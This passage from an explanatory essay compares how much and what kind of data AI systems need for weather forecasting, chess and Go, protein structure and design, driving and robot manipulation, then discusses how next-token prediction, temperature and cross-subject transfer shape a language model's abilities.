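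The test does not measure false alarms, because the team chose real storms and scored positions only where enough forecasts from every model contained the storm. It also does not test learning beyond the record, because the training data include storms of hurricane strength.

*Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 73 papers and found a similar pattern. AI models mostly do better on temperature extremes and cyclone paths. Physics-based models tend to do better on the intensity of events and on record-breaking events, which fewer studies cover.

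The weak winds have a fairly simple remedy. AI models usually learn from maps with points about 28 km apart, which blur the strongest winds near a cyclone's centre, so a model that reproduces these maps perfectly will forecast winds that are too weak. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind model, WeatherNext Cyclones, that was trained to predict both the usual maps and the measured position, size and wind speed of each storm. The measurements came from a database of nearly 5,000 cyclones that takes up about 10 megabytes, compared with 20 terabytes for the maps.

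The new model forecast intensity better than NOAA's specialised high-resolution hurricane model, even though its input was still the coarse maps. Its forecasts of path, intensity and size were on average as accurate as forecasts that leading models made a day or more later. The maps evidently contained enough information to predict strong winds, but training did not reward earlier models for extracting it, because their targets were the blurred winds.

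Specifying a task therefore includes choosing a target and a score, even when the record is as good as the weather's. A developer who sees a model understate extremes may conclude that data are missing when the score is at fault. A developer may also adjust the score when the problem is missing data. Giving rare events more weight in the loss is a common remedy, but Sun and colleagues point out that it cannot help with events that are not in the data.

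### Chaos sets a limit that data cannot remove

Early estimates of how much data weather forecasting needs were far too high. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of about 10³⁰ years. That estimate assumed that a forecaster would search the past for a day almost identical to today and see what followed, but a close match for the whole globe almost never occurs. Neural networks learn a rule that applies to many different states, and about forty years of data are enough for that. Anyone who estimates the data needed for a skill has to assume a method of learning, and the estimate can be far too high if there is a better method.

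Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that coarse training data also help. Small, fast motions in the air amplify errors, and a network trained on coarse data can learn their average effect without reproducing them. The version of Pangu-Weather with 24-hour time steps gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days, but the version with one-hour steps does so for only 2.0 days. Part of that gap may arise because the one-hour version takes 24 times as many steps, each with its own error. The researchers found the same pattern in a simplified model of the atmosphere, where they could control what the training data contained.

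None of this removes the limit set by chaos, the growth of small errors in the starting state. If such an error starts at e₀ and doubles every τ days, then after t days it is

e(t) = e₀ · 2^(t/τ)

Suppose errors double every two days, instruments measure temperature to within 0.1 degrees, and a forecast is useless once it is off by 6.4 degrees. The error reaches that size after six doublings, or 12 days. Instruments twice as precise would extend the useful forecast by only two days.

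The real atmosphere is harder to predict than this formula implies. Very small errors first affect small, fast motions, where they grow more quickly, and then spread to larger ones. Each improvement in measurement therefore extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first adds two days, the second one day, the third half a day, and so on, the total gain never reaches four days, however good the instruments become. This limit is the butterfly effect in its strict sense. AI weather models do not reproduce the effect, as Hassanzadeh and colleagues confirm, but it still occurs in the real atmosphere.

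More past data can improve a model's rule for how weather develops, but it cannot make today's measurements exact. Greater intelligence might lead to better instruments and more accurate probabilities, and seasonal averages would remain predictable to some extent. But even a superintelligent forecaster could not predict the exact temperature in Paris at noon on a given day three months ahead.

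## Why other narrow tasks need very different amounts of data

Weather models needed about forty years of worldwide measurements, but other narrow tasks need very different amounts of data. A program can reach superhuman strength at chess without training on any recorded games. Robots still struggle to tidy an ordinary room, even after people have spent a huge number of hours showing them how to handle objects.

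Narrow tasks need different amounts of data mostly because they differ in what people have already recorded, whether a computer can simulate the task exactly, how much depends on rare cases, and how serious mistakes are while the system is learning.

### Chess and Go

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone, without human games, an opening book or information about what each piece is worth (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

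AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. Given a position, the network outputs a probability p for each move and an estimate v of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The search then uses the rules to try continuations, mostly along moves that the network rates highly or that the search has not tried much. After 800 tries, it produces new move probabilities π, which are usually better than p because the search has looked ahead.

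Training repeats a loop:

1. AlphaZero plays a game against itself and picks each move with the probabilities in π.
2. When the game ends, the rules give the result z, which is −1, 0 or +1.
3. Training adjusts the network so that v moves towards z and p moves towards π.
4. The adjusted network plays the next games.

The loss adds up the two errors:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π · log p

The full version also has a small penalty for large parameters. Suppose the network gave a position 0.2 and the player to move went on to win. The first term is then 0.64, and training raises the estimate for positions like it. If the search gave a knight move 70% and the network had given it only 10%, the second term pushes the 10% up. The first games are random, but some end in checkmate, which is enough to start the process. As the network improves, its opponent and the examples it learns from improve too.

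AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours on 5,000 chips. It overtook Stockfish, then a champion chess program, after four hours, by which time it had played about 20 million games, according to *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025). In a 100-game match against Stockfish, the finished version won 28 games and drew the other 72. AlphaZero also played 24 million games of shogi and 21 million of Go.

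These are the numbers DeepMind used, but the minimum may be much lower. Extra matches required only computing time, so the team had little reason to limit them, and it stopped training after the same number of steps for all three games.

AlphaZero therefore fits premise 1, that a skill needs training data for that skill, but its need for data was not a bottleneck. It needed an enormous amount of chess data, and computers produced all of it in a working day because the rules of chess are enough to simulate games perfectly and verify their results. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that what the network learned also stayed within its game. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game.

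Even an exact simulator can leave gaps in the training data, because self-play mostly visits positions that the program steers towards. In 2023 a team led by Tony Wang and Adam Gleave published a program built only to beat KataGo, a top Go program trained in much the same way as AlphaZero. The new program won more than 97% of its games with an odd encircling strategy that strong players rarely try. KataGo could have generated any number of such games in training, but its self-play hadn't led it to them.

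### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and its shape largely determines what it does. Finding the shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Since 1971, researchers have deposited the structures they find in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which contained about 170,000 of them when DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 in 2020. At the commonly quoted figure of $100,000 per structure, determining them all again would cost about $17 billion.

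That is a small dataset by the standards of machine learning. AlphaZero played the same number of chess games in about two minutes. AlphaFold 2 needed so few structures partly because it also used a much larger set of protein sequences. Determining the order of amino acids in a protein is cheap, and biologists have collected hundreds of millions of these sequences from many kinds of organisms.

To predict a structure, AlphaFold 2 first searches the databases for related sequences and lines them up in rows, so that each column shows the same position in different species. If position 80 changes from a bulky amino acid to a small one whenever position 12 changes from small to bulky, the two positions probably touch in the folded protein, because a bulkier amino acid at one leaves less room at the other. The network passes information back and forth between the aligned sequences and a table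 of all pairs of positions, then turns the result into coordinates for the atoms. It feeds its answer back in a few times to refine it.

In training, the loss measures how far these atoms are from their positions in the laboratory structure. DeepMind also used a trained version of the network to predict shapes for about 350,000 sequences that had no known structure, and added the most confident predictions to the training set. These predictions are synthetic data, meaning data that a model or simulator produces. In a blind competition in 2020, AlphaFold 2's typical error was about one ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next best entry's was nearly three ångströms.

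The related sequences turned out to be essential. DeepMind's John Jumper and colleagues reported in 2021 that accuracy falls substantially when a protein has fewer than about 30 known relatives. The number of solved structures seems to matter less. An academic team that rebuilt the program as OpenFold trained it on about 10,000 protein chains, less than a tenth of the full set, and in the first phase of training it was almost as accurate as with all of them. The same physical laws apply to every protein, as they do to the weather, so a network can learn a lot from each example. Physics simulations can fold some small proteins but are far too slow for most, so laboratory data is hard to do without.

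Predicting the shape of a single ordinary protein is now routine, and DeepMind has published predictions for more than 200 million of them. The difficult cases in 2026 are proteins that change shape, proteins with few relatives, and proteins bound to other molecules, such as drugs. AlphaFold 3 extended the method to bound molecules in 2024. DeepMind's sister company, Isomorphic Labs, unveiled a drug-design system in February 2026 that it hopes will do better, according to LabCritics' *OpenAI Enters the AI-Bio Arms Race with GPT-Rosalind*. There is less public data on bound proteins, partly because drug companies keep many of their structures private.

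### A general-purpose model designs proteins

Protein design reverses the problem. The designer starts with what the protein should do, such as bind to a target in the body, and looks for a shape and sequence that will do it. Researchers usually use specialised models for this, such as RFdiffusion, which was trained on the Protein Data Bank. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could do much of this design work by reasoning and writing code.

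In the first laboratory test, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to bind to five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and helped choose which candidates to make, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). OpenAI's partner Onava tested 322 designs, and 35 of them, about 11%, bound to their targets. The original RFdiffusion paper reported 19%, but for different targets. IL-17A accounted for 18 of the 35 and TrkA for one (oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) lists all five targets).

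In a second test, GPT-6.2 wrote the sequences itself, redesigning the binding loops of six small antibodies. Of the 182 new versions, 128 (70%) bound. This task is probably easier, since it starts from antibodies that already work.

OpenAI also ran computer benchmarks. When the task was to build a protein around a given fragment, 43.7% of the designs from its best internal model met the criteria, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. On predicting how small molecules attach to proteins, GPT-6.2 was correct about 93% of the time, compared with 50% for the specialised model DiffDock-L. But the GPT-6 models are weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence, the task AlphaFold 2 was built for. OpenAI still used specialised models such as Boltz-2 and ESMFold2 to screen candidates, as the Chinese financial site 金融界 reports in *OpenAI称GPT-6无需专用生物模型可设计蛋白质结构，但筛选仍依赖专用模型*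 (2026).

The result counts against premise 3, the claim that learning one skill helps little with others, because OpenAI built GPT-6 for general use and it came close to specialised models on several of their own tasks. How strongly it counts depends on GPT-6's training data, which presumably included a great deal of biology and may have included the public structure files. OpenAI warns that memorised answers may have raised some of the benchmark scores. The 11% result also depended on specialised models that had learned from the precise record. Broad training seems to have replaced part of what a specialised dataset provides, and for the rest GPT-6 could use tools that other people had trained.

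### Driving

Ordinary driving is easy to record, since any car with cameras produces hours of it every day. But safety depends mostly on rare situations, and recording enough of them takes a very large number of miles.

Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of dangerous situation and each one occurs once in 100 million miles. A car will then meet some dangerous situation about every 100,000 miles. The chance that a fleet has never met a particular kind after n miles is

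P(never met) = e^(−n / 100 million)

After 271 million miles, about 7% of the 1,000 kinds, or roughly 70, would still be new to the fleet. If the same amount of danger were spread over 10,000 kinds, each occurring once in a billion miles, a car would still encounter one every 100,000 miles, but the fleet would not have encountered about 7,600 of them. The amount of data driving needs therefore depends on how varied the rare situations are, which nobody knows in advance. A system that generalises well from one kind to another needs less data.

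Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271 million miles on real roads without a human driver by June 2026, and they add about 50 million miles each quarter (El Español, *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre*, 2026). By Waymo's own figures, its cars have had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers and 95% fewer with serious injuries (Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) gives the difference as 841 injury crashes. Together these figures imply that Waymo's cars had about 185 injury crashes, or one every 1.5 million miles, where human drivers would have had about 1,025, or one every 264,000 miles.

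An independent study also favours Waymo, though by a smaller margin. It counted 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that such totals are hard to interpret because Waymo keeps changing its software and cars. Many of the miles were therefore driven by versions that Waymo has since replaced.

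Tesla has reported billions of miles with its supervised driving system, far more than Waymo. A person in those cars has to watch the road and take over when necessary, so the miles are much weaker evidence about what the system can do alone, though they may be just as useful for finding rare situations.

Simulation helps with the rare cases, and Waymo has its software drive tens of billions of simulated miles. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains why replaying a recording is not enough. If the simulated car brakes earlier than the real one did, the recorded traffic carries on as before and may drive straight through it. In a closed-loop simulation, the other cars react, but their reactions come from a model of how people drive. Unlike the rules of chess that AlphaZero used, that model can be wrong. Such a simulator can produce any number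 of variations on situations its developers know about, but it is less reliable for situations that neither they nor their data have covered.

Driving mistakes can also injure people. AlphaZero learned from millions of lost games, but a car learning from injuries would have to drive 264 million miles, at the human crash rate, to collect a thousand examples. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue, as Transformer reports, that self-driving cars followed a path like AlphaZero's but took decades instead of hours, because safety and practical limits slow down each round of learning.

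Waymo's recent trouble on California's freeways suggests that even a large amount of driving data can leave some situations poorly covered. On 11 November 2026 the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, after three of them had entered a closed construction zone six days earlier and another had tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. Waymo then paused its freeway rides nationwide. Similar incidents in May had already led to a pause and a round of fixes, according to Sataua. Nobody was hurt, and construction zones are not extremely rare. But Waymo had offered freeway rides in California for only a year, so most of its driverless miles probably came from city streets. This looks more like a shortage of coverage than of quantity, although the cars' use of the data they have may also be at fault.

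### Robot manipulation

Hardly any data existed for training robots to handle objects until people began to record it. Billions of videos show hands at work, but they do not contain the forces or the exact joint movements, and a robot's hand differs from a person's. Developers therefore rely on demonstrations, in which a person steers the robot's arms remotely while a computer records the camera images and the movements. A model then learns to predict the next movements from the images.

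An hour of this data takes an hour of somebody's time. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, trained its π0 model on about 10,000 hours in 2024. Another company, Generalist AI, reported 270,000 hours in November 2025, which is about 31 years of non-stop work by one robot. Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, puts the total at millions of hours and says this is still not enough for complex, open-ended tasks.

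Trained on such data, π0 could fold laundry and clear tables. A later model, π0.5, could put away dishes and tidy bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, though it often made mistakes. Only about 400 hours of its training data came from mobile robots doing household work. Most of the rest came from other robots, other tasks and the web, so its performance is some evidence that skills carry over from those sources. Physical Intelligence found that adding more homes to the training data kept improving results in new ones. With about 100 homes, the model did roughly as well in a new home as a version trained in that home.

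Long jobs remain much harder than short ones. If a robot gets each step right 98% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, it will finish a 50-step job only 36% of the time. To finish 95% of the time, it needs to get each step right 99.9% of the time. Demonstrations do little to teach recovery, because skilled operators rarely make mistakes. After a small error, the robot may be in a situation that its training data doesn't contain. A weather model has a similar problem when it works from its own imperfect forecast.

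Simulators can provide some of the data robots need. Many robots learn to walk in simulation, where falls do no damage. But the cloth, food and slippery surfaces common in a kitchen are much harder to simulate accurately. Learning on real hardware is slow, and a failed attempt may break something or need a person to reset the scene.

At least for many chores, the main obstacle is the robots' software rather than their bodies. Dwarkesh Patel notes that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm within hours, and the same arm can do far more under human control than on its own. More demonstrations are only one possible way to improve the software.

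### The five tasks compared

These tasks are all narrow, and all at least partly meet the tests for a well-specified task. They differ most in how quickly people can produce new useful examples. Chess computers generate more than a thousand games a second, while laboratories took about fifty years to determine the protein structures that AlphaFold 2 learned from. In chess, protein structure prediction and weather forecasting, a model can make millions of errors in training without hurting anyone. Cars and robots can practise freely only in simulators that are partly inaccurate, and their own actions lead them into situations missing from the recorded data.

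This supports premise 4, that missing data cannot be made quickly, more for physical skills than for others. It also means that a dataset's size is a poor guide to a task's difficulty. AlphaZero used more than 200 times as many chess games as AlphaFold 2 used structures, but the games were far easier to get.

| Task | Data behind leading systems | Exact simulator? | Rare cases | Cost of an error in training |
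|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | About 40 years of global maps, made from observations and a physics model | No, but good physics models | Important for extremes | None |
| Chess and Go | No human games; 44 million self-played games of chess and 21 million of Go | Yes, the rules | Few, though self-play can miss some | None |
| Protein structure | About 170,000 structures and hundreds of millions of sequences | No; physics simulations are too slow for most proteins | Proteins with few known relatives | None |
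| Driving | Hundreds of millions of driverless miles and tens of billions simulated | No; other drivers' reactions are estimates | Decisive for safety | Possible injury or death on the road, none in simulation |
| Robot manipulation | Hundreds of thousands of hours of demonstrations at one company, perhaps millions in all | No; cloth, food and friction are hard to simulate | Frequent, since every home differs | Damage and lost time on real robots, none in simulation |

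## How predicting human text produces broad ability

Models such as GPT-6, which came close to specialised models at designing proteins, start out by learning to predict text. That task is as well specified as weather forecasting, but a model's loss, which measures its prediction error, is only loosely related to the abilities people want, such as proving theorems or diagnosing illness. Nobody has a formula for calculating those abilities from the loss.

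Training a model to predict human text produced broader ability than most researchers expected. In 2020 OpenAI trained GPT-3 only to predict text, mostly from the web. It could translate, do some arithmetic and unscramble anagrams when a user typed in a few examples. The writer Gwern Branwen proposed an explanation that year in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, and people still argue about how much it explains.

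### The loss and its floor

A language model's loss on one token is the negative logarithm of p, the probability it gave that token after reading the ones before it. The average over T tokens is called the cross-entropy:

L = −(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

Suppose a text continues with "the kettle on", and the model gives these three tokens probabilities of 50%, 10% and 80%. Their losses are 0.69, 2.30 and 0.22, which average 1.07. If the model infers from earlier sentences that the scene is a kitchen and raises the probability of "kettle" to 40%, the average loss falls to 0.61.

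Cross-entropy lets a model give 50% each to two completely different continuations, whereas squared error pushes a model towards the average of the possible outcomes.

Even a perfect predictor has some loss. Suppose a story reports a coin toss. The best prediction is 50% for heads and 50% for tails, which costs 0.69 whichever comes up. A model that gives heads 90% will average 1.20 over many such stories. The 0.69 is the coin's entropy, which no model can remove, and the other 0.51 comes from the model's wrong odds. *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* gives the general rule: cross-entropy is the entropy of the text plus the gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones. The usual scaling law for language models therefore includes a constant:

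L = L₀ + a / N^α + b / D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and L₀ is the irreducible loss that would remain if both were infinite. DeepMind fitted this formula in 2022 and estimated L₀ at 1.69 per token. For its Chinchilla model, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives a total loss of 1.94. So about seven-eighths of Chinchilla's loss was irreducible by this estimate, and more parameters and data could remove only the remaining eighth. But L₀ is an extrapolation, and some of it may come from patterns that a different kind of model could learn.

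### What a model learns on the way down

Gwern describes how a model's text changes as its loss falls, giving rough loss figures in bits per character.

| Bits per character | What the model has learned by then |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing |
| About 5 | How often each letter occurs, and where spaces tend to fall |
| 3 to 4 | Spelling and punctuation |
| Just under 3 | Which words tend to appear together |
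| About 2 | Word order that starts to make sense |
| 1 to 2 | Sentences that sound human for a while |
| About 0.7 | What people achieve when they guess the next character |

The human figure is uncertain. In 1951, the mathematician Claude Shannon had people guess letters and estimated the entropy of English at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter.

The later steps lower the loss very little. In a sentence about a woman named Janelle who eats ice cream, a model that doesn't understand pronouns will guess "he" or "she" at random. This adds one bit to the loss, or less than 0.02 bits per character over the whole sentence. A contradiction between two pages of a story, such as a dead character who speaks, adds far less. Gwern concludes that "the last bits are deepest", because once a model has learned spelling and grammar, fixing the remaining errors mostly requires knowledge and reasoning.

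Arithmetic is an example of how a method can replace memorisation. A network could memorise the sums that appear most often on the web, and at first that takes less room than a general method for adding. But there are about 810 billion possible sums of two six-digit numbers, so a memorised table keeps failing on new ones. After enough examples, the general method predicts better than the table and takes up less of the network.

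Predicting text well also requires keeping track of plots and beliefs. When the detective in a novel is about to name the murderer, a model that relies only on how often each name appears will guess a main character. To do better, it has to keep track of who had a motive and who was in the house. The next sentence of a newspaper column depends on what its author believes, and the next line of a play depends on what the speaker has found out so far.

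In a few cases, researchers have studied a model's internal workings to find out whether it really works these things out. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes Anthropic's study of how its model Claude predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. Claude stores its count of the characters in the current line as a position on a six-dimensional spiral, and compares it with the line's width by something like a rotation. Nobody designed this method; training produced it because counting lowers the loss on the line-break token.

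Training also rewards looking ahead, even though the loss covers one token at a time. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* gives the example of chess, where predicting the next move well requires considering the rest of the game. A model can also reuse its computation on early tokens when predicting later ones, so training improves the early computation in ways that help later predictions.

### Predicting a writer can be harder than being one

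In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that predicting human text can take more intelligence than any of its writers had. Anyone with a computer can pick two large prime numbers and write down their product followed by the primes. To predict the primes from the product, a model would have to factor it, which is far harder. Scientists write a results section after the experiment is over, but the model has to predict the results from the methods. People make mistakes without trying, but predicting which mistake a particular person will make takes insight into that person. An author may have spent days on a paragraph that the model has to predict in a fixed number of steps per token.

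*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* also argues that learning to predict human text does not limit a model to human ability. For example, a doctor writing medical notes records the symptoms, waits for the scan and then records what it showed. A model that could predict the scan result from the symptoms alone would be better at diagnosis than the doctor needed to be to write the notes.

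Some readers of Yudkowsky's post objected that he had proved less than his wording suggested, because calculating digits of pi has no human ceiling either, so this isn't a special property of prediction. Yudkowsky agreed that he meant only that the task doesn't top out at human ability. A more important objection for how capable models become is that knowing the best possible score on a task doesn't help much in predicting the score a real network will reach. No language model will factor a 600-digit number between one token and the next, so text that requires this adds to the prediction error that a real model can't eliminate. Yudkowsky's argument shows that the task isn't capped at human ability, but it gives no reason to think that training on human text will take a model far above human level.

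Accurate prediction also requires a model to imitate poor work. If a school essay starts out muddled, the most likely continuation is also muddled, even if the model could write something clear. The same model can imitate a novelist, a nervous customer or a beginner at chess, depending on the text it has been given, so some researchers call it a simulator. A better simulator can portray more skilled characters, but it doesn't do so by default, so its output may be well below its ability. Developers use later stages of training to make the skilled and helpful character the default.

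### Low loss and useless facts

If most text is trivial, a model could lower its loss for a long time by learning trivia, and *Minimizing Loss ≠ Maximizing Intelligence* argues that this happens. A model trained on every recorded chess game learns to play well, but also learns how weak players blunder and which openings were fashionable in the 1960s. The records are several gigabytes, while the chess program Stockfish is only 3 or 4 megabytes. On this view, at least 99.9% of what the model learns has nothing to do with winning, and chess records are much cleaner than most data.

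The comparison of sizes can mislead. Stockfish is small partly because it searches millions of positions during a game instead of storing what to do in each. A skill that takes up little space may also need a huge amount of data to learn. Stockfish's developers trained its neural network on billions of positions.

Gwern gives a different reply. A model learns common trivia early because they are easy, so what remains to be learned is increasingly the hard material. But there are always more rare trivia to memorise, such as village football results, and one of Gwern's own reasons for doubt was that a model might keep absorbing facts without ever learning to reason. *larger language models may disappoint you* describes a worse possibility, in which most of the important abilities come only with the last tiny reduction in loss before the floor. A model could then follow its scaling law perfectly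 without ever acquiring them.

The evidence since then suggests that both sides were partly right. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), an essay based on experience of training models, says that early gains in predicting web text improved nearly every ability at once, including mathematics and programming. As models grew, the link between predicting web text and these other abilities weakened. A model trained on unfiltered web text learns forum slang and celebrity gossip long before it learns any serious mathematics, which is rare in that text.

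Developers responded by changing the mix of training text. If a model's loss on mathematics falls by 0.2, its average loss falls by only 0.0002 when mathematics makes up 0.1% of the text, but by 0.04 when it makes up 20%. The same improvement then counts 200 times as much. According to the essay, this is a large part of why small recent models beat enormous ones from a few years ago. The essay also found no need to start training with easy material. Difficult mathematics often has a lower loss than a random blog, because a proof follows a logic that the model can learn, while a blogger may suddenly change the subject or name a friend.

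This answers the objection, but it requires more of developers. They can make the score reflect the abilities they want more closely, but they have to know which abilities those are and find text that shows them. General intelligence then depends partly on which subjects they choose, rather than emerging simply from training on the web.

### Exceeding the people in the data

An imitator can outperform everyone it imitates if their mistakes differ. If three people each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 60% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 65% of the time. With 101 such people, the majority will be right about 98% of the time.

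A language model can take this kind of vote through a setting called temperature, written τ. It controls how the model chooses from its own probabilities:

p′ᵢ = pᵢ^(1/τ) / Σ pⱼ^(1/τ)

At a temperature of τ = 1, the model picks each option with the probability it predicts for that option. Suppose it predicts that people in a given chess position will play one move 40% of the time, another 35% and a third 25%. At τ = 0.1, the model plays the first move about 79% of the time, and as τ approaches zero, it plays that move almost always. If people tend to agree on good moves and blunder in different ways, the most common move is usually a good one.

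Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this on chess in *Transcendence*. They took about a billion games from the website Lichess and trained small models, with 50 million parameters each, to predict the record of a game character by character. The models were given neither a board nor the rules. One was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, a beginner's level, and two others on games by players rated up to 1300 and 1500. Each model then played 100 games against the chess engine Stockfish at each of three strengths, with five failed attempts at a legal move counted as a loss.

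At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a level of roughly 1500, though the team elsewhere gives about 1450 for the first. At 1450, the first model would score about 93% against the best players in its training data. The advantage disappears at a temperature of 1. The team proved that this must happen in their idealised setting, because a model that copies a mixture of players gets the average of their results. Most of the gain came from a few critical positions in which a typical player might blunder.

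The model trained only on games by players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. The team's explanation is that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random slips, but a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player who does. A vote among players can't help when they all miss the same idea. Games between stronger players were less varied, which fits this explanation, though the team could measure this only in positions that came up often, mainly in the opening.

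*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from partly the same group, added two other ways for a model to exceed its sources. The team invented a world of fictional people and places, and trained a model on text about it generated from simulated experts with limited knowledge. They first confirmed the effect of voting. With 100 experts who each had 20% of the facts right, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly, because the experts' errors were scattered over many wrong answers and the right one was still the most common.

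In real life, people often share the same misconception, and then voting fails. A model can still do well if people write mostly about what they know. Lawyers, for instance, write more about contracts than other people do. In the simulation, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, but with enough experts the model came close to perfect. When people write about what they know, a language model gains a breadth that no single person has, without needing any new ideas.

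The hardest test required combining facts from different experts. One expert might know which city is a country's capital, and another who that city's mayor is, but neither can name the mayor of the country's capital. A model with a billion parameters answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies, even though it recalled the separate facts almost perfectly. Varied wording in the training text raised this to 37%. When the model wrote out the intermediate step, it got more than 60% right, because each step then required only a fact that one of the experts knew.

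These experiments produced only knowledge that the data already implied. Abreu and colleagues exclude "skill discovery" from their scheme, and Zhang, Zhu and colleagues say their result is evidence that errors were removed, but not evidence of new abstract reasoning. AlphaZero became much stronger at chess than the models that learned to imitate people's moves, and it learned by adjusting its play towards moves that won.

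How far prediction can take a model beyond its training text depends on the field. Every theorem follows from axioms that are already in the text, so a model that can combine known steps in long enough chains can prove something new. Existing papers probably also contain connections that no reader has made, since nobody has read them all. But someone has to test a new drug to find out whether it damages the liver, because the answer doesn't follow from any amount of text. Prediction can therefore take a model past any individual person and some way past what people collectively know. To go further, the model needs results from outside the text, such as a checked proof or an experiment.

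### How far one subject helps with another

Premise 3 of the bottleneck argument is that learning one skill helps little with others. Human languages provide the most precise measurements. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, compared a model trained on one language with a model trained half on that language and half on another. Their score can be written as

transfer = 2 − (tokens the two-language model needs) / (tokens the one-language model needs)

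The score compares how many training tokens the two models need to reach the same loss in the first language. Suppose a model trained only on French needs 42 billion. If a model trained on equal parts French and English needs 84 billion, it has seen the same amount of French, so the English didn't help and the score is 0. If it needs only 63 billion, the score is 0.5. A score of 1 would mean that English text was as useful as French text for learning French, and a negative score means that the English slowed the learning of French.

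The team measured transfer between 80 pairs of languages directly and estimated the rest of a 38-by-38 table. Related languages helped each other, as with Spanish and Portuguese or Swedish and Norwegian. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, and French for 16. But in models of this size (2 billion parameters), a second language on average interfered more than it helped. On a normalised version of the score, the average was −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that don't. Urdu and Pashto did badly with every partner.

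The interference shrinks as models get larger, which suggests that the languages were competing for capacity in a small network. Loss is also a strict measure of transfer, because predicting Swahili depends heavily on Swahili vocabulary and grammar. A model could learn medicine from English and use it in Swahili without much effect on the loss. Even so, transfer is regular enough to be useful for planning. Longpre and colleagues tested their formula on language mixtures it had not been fitted to. It explained 82% of the variation in loss when it gave specific partner languages their own weights, and 66% when it lumped them together. *ShapleyLaw* (2026) also predicts the loss in each language from the total help that language gets from the others.

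Whether training on one academic subject helps with another depends on what the text contains. *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, sorted by type, to test many developers' belief that training on computer code improves general reasoning. Pure code made models much better at programming but not at general reasoning, and by displacing other material, it worsened results on difficult mathematics. The benefit credited to code came from mixed documents, in which someone explains a program or works through a problem in words. Increasing the share of these structured examples within the same amount of mathematical text improved results on hard problems and did little harm to programming.

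Apparent transfer can also come from unnoticed examples of the second skill in the training data. *Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025) describes a cleaned-up collection of mathematical web pages. Models with 8 billion parameters trained on it also improved at programming, scoring 37.2% on a standard test, 3 points more than with a rival collection. The developers found that about 4.3 million samples in the collection contained snippets of code, which earlier collections had often mangled. The models probably improved at programming because they were trained on this code.

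Narrow training produces narrow skill even when the output looks thoughtful. For *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026), researchers skipped pretraining altogether for some models and trained them directly on worked solutions. A model with 14 billion parameters learned to write coherent mathematical reasoning this way. But models trained on mathematics failed at programming, and those trained on programming failed at mathematics. (Reinforcement learning gives a mixed picture: in *When Domains Interact* (2026), practice in any of four subjects raised a small model's mathematics score by about 20 points, while logic and puzzles improved mainly with practice of their own.)

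Premise 3 is too strong in general, but it describes many pairs of subjects quite well. Skills carry over when they share a structure that is visible in the text, as with related languages or worked explanations in different fields. Similarly, in the cyclone experiment, data on strong cyclones in another ocean helped but data on winter storms did not. However, most of these language experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones, and the effect of size in *ATLAS* suggests that the experiments understate how much the largest models transfer.

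### Why rare skills stay weak

Where transfer is weak, a model's ability at a skill depends on how often that skill appears in the data. *Whence the Fractals in our Stars* (2026) argues that scaling laws come from the data themselves. Natural data contain a few very common patterns and a long tail of rarer ones, with frequencies that follow a power law, and a model learns them roughly from most to least common. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) supports a related idea. Its theory predicts how fast the loss falls with more data from two measured properties of the text: how much a longer context reduces uncertainty about the next token, and how quickly the connection between two tokens fades with distance. The predictions fitted well for two kinds of network trained on two fairly small datasets, one of simple stories and one of Wikipedia articles.

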